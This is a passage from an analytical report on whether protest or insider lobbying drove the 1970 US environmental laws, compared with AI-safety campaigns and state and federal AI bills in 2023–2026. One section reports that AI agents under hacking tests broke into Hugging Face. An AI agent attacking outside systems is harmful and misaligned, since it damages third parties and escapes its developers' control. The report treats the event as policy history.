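| Farber, 1992 | Public mobilization | Size of Earth Day | Participation does not reveal motives, and NEPA came first |
| Lazarus, 2003 | Public mobilization and competition between the parties | Reluctant legislators voted yes | Cannot separate the public's effect from the parties' |
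| Schroeder, 1998 | Voters, and politicians who compete for them | Growth in group membership, Nixon's rivalry with Muskie | Size of the voting bloc is a guess, and industry's failure remains unexplained |
| Johnston, 2014 | Legislators who serve regional interests | Regional split over clean air areas in 1977 | The Senate was unanimous in 1970 |

Although their theories differ, these scholars all assume that many Americans wanted less pollution by 1970, and none claims that the public decided what the laws would contain. Schroeder points out that even Farber relied heavily on political entrepreneurs to explain how public feeling became legislation. None of the seven accounts treats the professional organizations or their lawsuits as the main reason Congress passed the laws, which is consistent with the weak evidence for their influence before 1971.

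Farber and Wilson disagree about whether citizens had to act or politicians only had to fear that they might. Farber treats mass participation as essential, while in Wilson's account a legislator may give way to voters who have not yet done anything. Both accounts fit 1970, when millions of people took part in Earth Day and Nixon and Muskie were competing for their votes.

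## Statistical tests of protest, lobbying and opinion, 2004–2026

Since 2004, sociologists have used records spanning many years to test whether protest leads Congress to pass environmental laws, because the history of one law cannot show whether citizens had to act in 1970 or whether politicians' fear that they might was enough. If protest has this effect, years with more protest should lead to more environmental laws, after allowing for other influences such as elections.

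### Protests and the number of laws

Jon Agnone presented an early test in 2004, as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. He compared the passage of 406 pro-environmental laws between 1960 and 1994 with the protests listed in the *New York Times* index. Each additional protest in a year was associated with about 2.2 percent more laws. Lobbying, petitions and lawsuits had little effect in his analysis, and neither did public opinion on its own. Agnone thought lawmakers already knew that most people favored protecting the environment, but did not act until protests drew their attention.

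In the version Agnone published in 2007, with data running to 1998, the effect of one protest was down to 1.2 percent. A moderate amount of protest raised the yearly number of laws by 9.5 percent, according to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, and protest and favorable opinion together did more than either alone. These effects are small. Agnone's 406 laws came at about 12 a year, so 1.2 percent is about a seventh of a law and 9.5 percent is about one law. Election timing and party control mattered far more. In the 2004 version, a bill was more than three times as likely to pass in a congressional election year, and 75 percent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both chambers.

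The Grist article used these results to argue for spending more on protest and less on advocacy. It estimated that Step It Up, a set of climate rallies with a budget of $100,000, would by itself improve the odds of federal action by 1.2 to 10 percent, while more than $150 million a year of advocacy would have no measurable effect. Agnone's figure cannot support that estimate because it is an average across all kinds of environmental laws, and the odds of one contested climate bill may be quite different.

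### Hearings before laws

Agnone then studied two stages of lawmaking, committee hearings and the passage of laws, with the sociologists Johnson and McCarthy. They described their data in a 2006 draft, *Where and How Do Movements Matter*. They found 482 environmental events in *New York Times* reports from 1961 to 1990 and divided them into two kinds. Outsider tactics were demonstrations, marches and civil disobedience. Insider tactics included lawsuits, press conferences and distributing information. They also used a directory of associations to count the national environmental organizations that existed each year, drawing on 608 organizations in all.

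Their model for laws has the form

*L* = exp(*a* + *bP* + other terms)

where *L* is the expected number of environmental laws in a year, *P* is the number of protests in the year before, and *b* is the strength of the link between them. The exponential makes effects multiply. If *b* is 0.026, one extra protest multiplies the expected number of laws by 1.026, an increase of 2.6 percent. The other terms cover elections, party control, public opinion, press coverage, air pollution and the rest of the movement's activity. The model for hearings is similar.

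Congress averaged 67 environmental hearings and 11 environmental laws a year. The table shows the draft's estimates converted to percentages, first without and then with an adjustment for the number of hearings the year before.

| Increase in the previous year | Hearings | Hearings, allowing for earlier hearings | Laws | Laws, allowing for earlier hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more protest | +4.9% | +2.6% (not significant) | +2.6% (not significant) | −0.9% (not significant) |
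| One more insider event | +4.2% | +2.9% | +2.6% | +0.2% (not significant) |
| 100 more organizations | +41% | +33% | +18% | −3% (not significant) |

The number of organizations was the most reliably linked to hearings. Laws depended mainly on hearings. Ten extra hearings in one year were associated with nearly 20 percent more laws in the next. After allowing for those hearings, none of the three kinds of movement activity was significantly linked to laws by itself. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the movement affected laws mainly by influencing what Congress discussed. This makes sense, because a committee can hold a hearing easily, while a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president.

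In *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010) concluded that organizations mattered most for hearings, and that the movement affected laws directly only when it used a lot of both insider and outsider tactics in the same year. After a year with no protests, an extra lawsuit or press conference was associated with almost no change in the number of laws (an estimated 1.4 percent fewer). After a year with ten protests, it was associated with an estimated 3.5 percent more laws.

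The draft suggests that a radical fringe makes politicians more willing to deal with moderates. But its outsider category includes ordinary marches as well as civil disobedience, so the result does not show that radicalism helped. The draft also tests seven combinations of this kind for each outcome with only 30 years of data, which raises the risk that one of them looks important by chance.

Two other results in the draft are reasons for caution. In the full model, each one-point rise in public support for government action went with 7 percent fewer laws. Johnson and colleagues suggested that opinion works through hearings, but that would explain why opinion had no separate effect, not why its effect was negative. More likely, the model could not separate the effects of several things that rose over the same decades. The number of organizations, for instance, had a correlation of 0.83 with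 the previous year's hearings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Johnson and colleagues also reported that more pollution went with fewer laws, perhaps because of industry lobbying, but the draft's appendix gives the identical figures for press coverage, so one of the labels must be wrong.

### How far these results conflict

Agnone's article finds that protest increased the number of laws passed, while his study with Johnson and McCarthy finds no separate effect. Part of the difference arises because the joint study controls for the number of congressional hearings. If ten protests led committees to hold 20 extra hearings, and those hearings led to four laws, an analysis that compared only years with the same number of hearings would find no effect of protest, even though protest caused all four laws.

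The rest of the difference may be noise. Before controlling for hearings, the later study estimated 2.6 percent more laws per protest, close to Agnone's first figure of 2.2 percent, but with a margin of error from about −0.7 to +6.1 percent. After controlling for hearings, the range is about −3.4 to +1.7 percent, which still includes the 1.2 percent that Agnone published. The later study therefore neither confirmed his effect nor ruled it out. Thirty yearly observations are too few to distinguish a small effect from none when there are as many as ten explanatory factors.

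### Following bills through Congress

*Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) covered the same years, 1961–1990, and also found no direct effect of protest on laws. Insider activity raised the rate of hearings. Rising air pollution and the party makeup of Congress affected how often laws with a major impact passed, but not how often environmental laws passed in general. The laws of 1970 were exceptionally strict, so a model that predicts the usual output of Congress may not explain them well.

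Analyzing individual bills provides far more data than analyzing years. *Friends or Foes* (Olzak, Soule and colleagues, 2016) followed more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996 and estimated what made them become law sooner. Bills became law sooner when there were more environmental lobbying organizations, but protest by a sponsor's constituents had no effect on the timing. Sponsors whose environmental voting records were close to the middle of Congress did better than those with more extreme records. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in *Environmental legislation* (2014), reported that the movement's strong allies were significantly less likely to get their bills enacted.

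That does not necessarily mean moderates are more useful to a movement, because they may simply introduce milder bills. If one senator's bill requires a 90 percent cut in emissions and fails, while another's requires 10 percent and passes, only the second senator counts as successful. Counting enacted bills also misses changes to a bill already moving through Congress, such as the addition of Eagleton's 1975 deadline to the clean air law.

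The period studied is a bigger problem for explaining the laws of 1970. The data cover only one of the four major laws, the Endangered Species Act. During the study period, EDF and NRDC were established and business had begun to organize against them, so the finding about lobbying cannot be applied to the earlier years, when the new groups had hardly any lobbyists.

### Allies and public opinion

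Giugni (2004), in *Social protest and policy change*, compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. In a later article on the American data for 1975–1995, Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, set out three ways in which protest might change policy. Applied to Earth Day, they would work as follows:

- **Direct effect:** the crowds persuaded Congress without anyone's help.
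- **Indirect effect:** the crowds first won over voters or powerful politicians, who then changed the law.
- **Joint effect:** the crowds mattered only because sympathetic politicians or a sympathetic public, or both, were there at the same time.

He found that the movements had little if any effect on policy, and that any effect required protest, political allies and favorable public opinion together. He had expected the ecology movement to have the easiest task of the three, because most people agree with its aims and it does not threaten the core interests of the state.

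Giugni measured policy by government spending. He reasoned that laws differ greatly in importance, whereas an extra dollar counts the same every year. But the 1970 limits on car emissions cost car makers a great deal and the government very little, so they would barely show up in federal spending.

The sociologist Paul Burstein argues that public opinion explains policy better than movement organizations do, because legislators who want to be re-elected usually vote with the majority. Giugni cites him for the claim that the apparent effect of protest shrinks or disappears once a study includes public opinion. But Johnson and colleagues cite one of the same works, a 2002 review by Burstein and April Linton, for the finding that organizations do not lose influence when a study includes public opinion. Both could be right, since the first claim is about protest and the second about organizations.

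Burstein's argument has the same problem as controlling for hearings. If Earth Day changed public opinion and opinion then changed the law, a study that holds opinion constant will leave out that effect. His argument also needs refining to fit the clean air laws, because most Americans already favored stricter controls in 1967, when Congress passed the weak Air Quality Act. If public opinion explains the stricter law of 1970, the important change was in salience, or how much the issue mattered to people.

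### What yearly counts miss about 1970

These studies differ in what they tried to explain, and only three of them include 1970 at all.

| Study | Years | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnone, 2007 | 1960–1998 | Number of laws | Protest raises it, more so when opinion is favorable |
| Olzak and Soule, 2009 | 1961–1990 | Hearings and laws | Insider activity raises hearings; protest has no direct effect on laws |
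| Johnson and colleagues, 2010 | 1961–1990 | Hearings and laws | Organizations raise hearings; laws need protest and insider activity together |
| Giugni, 2007 | 1975–1995 | Government spending | Protest needs allies and favorable opinion |
| Olzak and colleagues, 2016 | 1973–1996 | Speed at which bills pass | Lobbying organizations help; protest does not |

Even the studies that include 1970 measure that year's protests poorly. Local volunteers organized about 12,000 events for Earth Day, but Johnson and colleagues, who used reports in the *New York Times*, count no more than 17 protests in any year. They acknowledge that newspapers favor large, nearby and confrontational events. Counting reported events also gives a march by 200 people the same weight as one by 100,000. These data can therefore make 1970 look like any other busy year, even though it had the largest environmental demonstration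 in American history.

Timing is another problem. Johnson and colleagues matched each year's laws with the previous year's protests, which is normally sensible because causes precede effects. But this pairs the clean air law, which Nixon signed on 31 December 1970, with the protests of 1969, and Earth Day with the laws of 1971. If Earth Day did strengthen the clean air bill within eight months, their method could not detect it.

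A count of laws also doesn't measure how strict they are. A law that requires a 90 percent cut in car emissions counts the same as one that renames a research program, so the count cannot explain why the laws of 1970 were so demanding.

The data on public opinion are little better. Johnson and colleagues used an index that Agnone had built from 64 poll readings taken between 1954 and 2000, and they note that no regular series existed before 1970. The index also measures how many people wanted the government to do more, whereas the biggest recorded change in opinion in the late 1960s was in how high people ranked pollution among the nation's problems.

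Insider work is even harder to count. Newspapers almost entirely ignored the bargaining between Jackson and Muskie over NEPA, so it would not appear in a dataset built from press reports. Such reports also miss the expertise that groups give to legislators. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* points out that most research treats movements as a sign of how strongly constituents feel, although movements also produce scientific knowledge that committees can use.

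The categories do not match the four channels either. In a review of research on movements, Amenta (2010) counts established organizations such as the National Organization for Women as part of a movement but treats public opinion as separate. Johnson and colleagues also count professional groups as part of the movement, and many of the organizations founded in their period had few active members. Their strongest result, the link between organizations and hearings, may therefore reflect professional advocacy as much as public mobilization. Their insider category includes lawsuits, so their results cannot separate the effect of litigation from that of other kinds of pressure.

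The most serious difficulty is that politics can cause protest. Olzak and Soule found that protest increased after periods of insider activity, and Earth Day began in a senator's office. A third factor can also cause both protest and legislation. Suppose an oil spill leads to ten protests and separately persuades Congress to pass two laws. An analysis that leaves out the spill will attribute a fifth of a law to each protest. A review of Giugni's book, also called *Social Protest and Policy Change*, raises the general objection that whatever provokes a movement also tends to move public opinion and put pressure on institutions.

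The finding about allies in power is easy to misread because it rests largely on a comparison between the 1960s and later decades. In the draft by Johnson and colleagues, protest was less closely linked to new laws when the president was a Democrat, which seems to fit 1970, when Nixon was president. However, Democrats held the presidency for only 12 of the 30 years studied, and eight of those came before 1969, when the movement was small and Congress was only beginning to regulate pollution.

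Gregory Petrow, a political scientist, suspects that researchers find so little effect because they study one movement and one policy at a time. He finds that liberal movements, taken together, affect public opinion and the direction of votes in Congress, especially when more Democrats are in office. His approach may suit 1970, since several of Earth Day's organizers had worked in other causes, but it makes the environmental movement's own contribution harder to identify.

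### Newer studies of protest

More recent research can often separate the effects of protest from those of other causes more convincingly, because it compares many places or tracks opinion from day to day. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) collects many findings favorable to protest. The Fund gives money to protest groups, so it has an interest in showing that protest works.

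Some of the studies in its review directly concern lawmaking. In Belgium between 1993 and 2000, each additional peaceful demonstration was associated with 1 percent more laws on the issue, which is close to Agnone's figure for the United States. Another study found that members of Congress whose districts had larger Tea Party protests in 2009 voted more conservatively that year and the next. It used rainfall to separate the effect of the protests from each district's existing views, much as Hungerman and Moorthy later did for Earth Day. In Germany, people were 1.2 percent more likely to report concern about climate change in the two weeks after a climate protest.

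The review is less careful with findings that might count against protest. It says Olzak and Soule found that more protest led to more hearings, but in their abstract they attribute the effect to "institutional" (insider) activity. It leaves out the 2016 study of 12,000 bills. It also warns readers about experiments with hypothetical protests when the results suggest that disruption can backfire, yet cites a similar experiment as evidence for protest. In that experiment, Belgian politicians moved toward the protesters' position after reading invented news stories. This is still useful evidence that politicians pay attention to the size and unity of a crowd, but it does not show how long their new views last or whether they would vote on them.

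The Climate Emergency Fund reports that Amenta and his colleagues reviewed research on 54 movements and found that 50 had some positive effect on policy. The Fund acknowledges that researchers tend to choose large movements, such as those for civil rights and labor. They are unlikely to study forgotten movements, so the success rate among published cases is probably higher than the success rate of protest overall.

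Gethin and Pons (2024), in the working paper *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, dealt with this problem by looking for every large wave of protest between January 2017 and May 2022. They identified 14 movements from sudden surges in protest among about 110,000 events. All 14 were on the political left, and they included the Women's March, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the climate strikes and the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd.

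The study used three comparisons because each has a different weakness. The first tracked the whole country before and after a movement began, but other events could have changed opinion at the same time. For example, people may have reacted to George Floyd's death rather than to the protests. The second kept only the six movements that no particular event had set off. The third compared counties that had more protest with counties that had less, which removes the effect of national events but misses any effect that protests had through national news.

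Internet searches and posts about an issue rose sharply when a movement began, then returned to normal within two weeks. Views on policy and voting intentions barely moved. Black Lives Matter was the exception, though that result depended partly on the method. The size of the protests does not explain the exception, because two Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives drew more people. One survey had about 500,000 respondents, so the margins of error are much narrower than in the studies of yearly laws, and narrow enough to rule out all but small effects for most movements.

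Gethin and Pons studied a more divided electorate than that of 1970, when supporters of both parties wanted cleaner air and many had not yet thought much about the issue. They tested how the protests affected voters, but not whether the protests influenced legislators or changed any law. A member of Congress who sees a large crowd may worry about the next election even if polls have not changed.

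Their finding about short bursts of attention is, however, a reason to give the polls of 1970 less weight, because part of the 36-point rise that Gallup recorded just after Earth Day may have been a similar temporary peak. But Nixon proposed national air standards two months before Earth Day, and Muskie held out for the 1975 deadline eight months after it, so neither man was reacting only to a two-week burst of interest.

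## Public campaigns and insider work on AI risk, 2023–2026

Protests about AI have so far been tiny compared with Earth Day. PauseAI, formed in 2023 to demand a pause in developing the most advanced "frontier" AI models, drew only a few dozen people to a London protest in summer 2025. In late February 2026 it joined a new group, Pull the Plug, for the largest AI protest Britain had seen, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards.

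The marchers all wanted to slow AI down, but for different reasons. PauseAI's leaders spoke about threats to human existence. A group of illustrators came because they thought AI companies were copying their work and replacing them, and others worried about data centers, children or corporate power. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion started Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops.

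In March, the "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if all their rivals did the same. A reader commenting on Transformer's London report that month claimed the movement had 35 local groups in the United States.

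In April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

### Opinion and salience

Far more people support controls on AI than have marched for them. Wiblin, who favors strong AI laws, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

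It is harder to tell how much weight people give the issue. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. Days before the congressional elections of November 2026, HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Yet in an exit poll on election day, 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice.

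The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Gallup made people choose between problems in 1970, but the exit poll let voters call AI, inflation and health care all major factors. It also combined AI with data centers, so voters angry about their electricity bills gave the same answer as voters afraid of losing control of the technology. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing to the Democrats.

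### From private meetings to public letters

For years, AI safety specialists mostly avoided the public and worked through researchers, company executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous systems. Some of the best-known have since changed course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco rally a month later. In July, employees of AI companies published their own concerns in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

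The companies also lobby on bills, and not always on the same side. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, the year before. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that after technology lobbyists objected to early drafts of SB 53, late amendments cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill and was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

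### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Alex Bores, a state assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, sponsored it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores thought companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He showed the leading developers one draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and some commented in detail. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he complained that California venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill.

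The legislature passed the act in June 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. These companies had to publish detailed safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company could not release a model if its own tests showed that the model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

The bill looked popular. Of 79 letters legislators received, 73 supported it, and a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers did too. Its backers included labor groups, some startups and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, later credited parents across the state with helping push it "over the finish line".

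New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can make her signature conditional on later changes. Industry groups used the six-month wait to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. It also sent voters text messages against the act, and Gounardes mocked their warnings as exaggerated.

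Both sides helped raise money for Hochul's re-election. In October, Bores co-hosted an event with AI experts and software engineers that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from the president of the industry group Tech:NYC and from Ron Conway, an investor who helped fund the campaign against AI regulation.

In December Hochul replaced the bill's entire text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors could not stop the rewrite but won back some of their wording. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists among their wins the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and a new state office to oversee AI. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and fines fell by 90 percent. Hochul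 signed the act on 19 December and the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two states' laws.

The 72-hour deadline matters less than it seems, because the amendments also changed which incidents companies must report. Suppose a hacker steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and could use them to build a version without safeguards. The original act required the company to tell the state within 72 hours. Under the amended act, the company usually has to report the theft only if somebody later dies or is injured. It must give an earlier warning only if it foresees a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

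Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. His account is good evidence that her office weakened the bill, but it doesn't establish why. Hochul may have been responding to lobbyists or donors, or she may have wanted the same rules as California. Public support in the polls did not keep the strictest provisions in the bill, and few of the 84 percent can have known the difference between an "incident" and a "critical incident".

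### Illinois SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic began Illinois's 2026 legislative session on opposite sides of a liability bill. OpenAI backed the bill, SB 3444, which would shield a developer from liability if its model helped to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, a bill on safety plans and child protection. Experts expected the liability bill to fail, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

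Both companies then supported SB 315, a bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. The sponsors took most of the bill from the California and New York laws but added an annual audit by an outside firm. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, helped shape the bill, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

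Trade associations focused their opposition on the audit. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, argued that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Amendments then clarified what an audit must cover, who may carry it out and how to protect trade secrets. Schweikert's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (2026) says these changes addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency.

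Legislators also gave companies until 2028 to comply and specified that the act does not let private citizens sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, whereas the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
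|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue, with very large models |
| Releasing a model that fails the company's own safety tests | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, but usually only after harm | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
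| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

The auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan and does not assess how good the plan is. Wisor pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York had passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it in negotiations, though Dougherty describes New York's law as still requiring a single audit. The clearest political difference in Illinois was that the two best-known developers supported the bill, so the trade associations could not claim to speak for the whole industry. One of them, OpenAI, told an Illinois committee that matching laws in several states could create a "de facto national direction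 of travel", which would spare it from following many different sets of rules. Car makers had accepted weak federal limits in the 1960s for much the same reason.

Neither state law came out of a mass campaign. Legislators wrote both with advice from specialists and companies, and the fights over them were mostly about particular clauses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Days after Pritzker signed SB 315, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

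Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

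However, the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran had probably been working on the bill already, since two days is very little time to write one. If so, the break-in gave them a good moment to introduce it, as the Santa Barbara oil spill did for Jackson's bill in 1969.

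The Hugging Face break-in was one of several events that could have raised public concern. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, worry about AI grew during 2026 amid a series of AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centers. Because these overlapped, the rise in concern does not show how much the break-in contributed.

It did not produce a quick federal law. Two months later, Congress was still far from agreement and President Donald Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the elections was almost gone, though a few senators were still trying.

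The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, a board committee on safety and, like SB 315, an outside auditor, but a company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

The administration has since put some pressure on developers to meet the accord's aims. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a proposed requirement for government approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, federal control over new models is stronger in practice than the accord suggests, but a president could drop it without asking Congress.

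### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of political committees tried to influence who would write any federal law. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million by September from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. These figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

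Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. At the time of the count, 41 had won and two races were still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The contested races in the table are more informative.

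| Race | What AI groups or candidates did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary, June | Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House primary, March | A Public First committee spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Colorado House | Public First backed Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law | Rutinel won |
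| California House | Public First backed Scott Wiener, author of SB 53 | Wiener won |
| California House | Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez | Gomez lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a related committee spent over $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa campaigned on unease about data centers | Hinojosa won |

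The result of the Bores race is the hardest to interpret. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Attacks may have hurt him more than friendly advertising helped, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to either.

Both networks spent most of their money early, putting $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR News summarizes. The Intercept's explanation was that the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centers were. But Leading the Future said early money does more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.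 Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in September Brockman also backed out of a planned gift of another $25 million.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Miller and colleagues read the elections as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, and several winning Democrats said the same. The results fit that reading but do not establish it, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in a national landslide that included seats where AI was hardly an issue. A candidate who campaigned against data centers might have won without mentioning them. As with the "Dirty Dozen", the belief that politicians lost their seats over the issue could still affect how the remaining members vote.

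### Congress after the elections

The elections quickly changed what members of Congress were willing to propose, even though the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. By 4 December, members had three substantial bills on frontier AI before them, one still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

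| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A license for each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

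The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with pacing, the subject of the employees' July letter, though the letter may not have inspired it. The bill could also let regulators ban AI research that runs without human oversight. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers a serious weakness given how fast AI is changing.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a reversal for the FRONTIER Act. The original version, which Trahan wrote with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

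Members of Congress have begun to argue about who should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, who admitted to "a perception that we haven't done anything", proposed a special committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee chairs lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Jackson and Muskie also fought over jurisdiction in 1969. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills.

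Congress has moved faster on data centers than on frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier models. Lieu's Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and he wanted a vote on it before that Congress ended.

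A strong bill would need Republican votes next year too. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

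## Does the 1970 case support public campaigning on AI?

People who want strict laws on AI disagree about how much to involve the public, and both sides draw on environmental history. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, is a leading supporter of a public campaign to halt frontier AI development. Leicht argued in a September 2025 essay, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good.

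### The case for a public campaign

Supporters of a pause argue that while experts can persuade a legislator that a bill is wise, letters, protests and polls can persuade her that it will help her keep her seat. They also expect public pressure to make insiders' work easier, because a company that faces a hostile public has more reason to let outsiders test its models, and a licensing bill looks moderate next to a demand to stop development.

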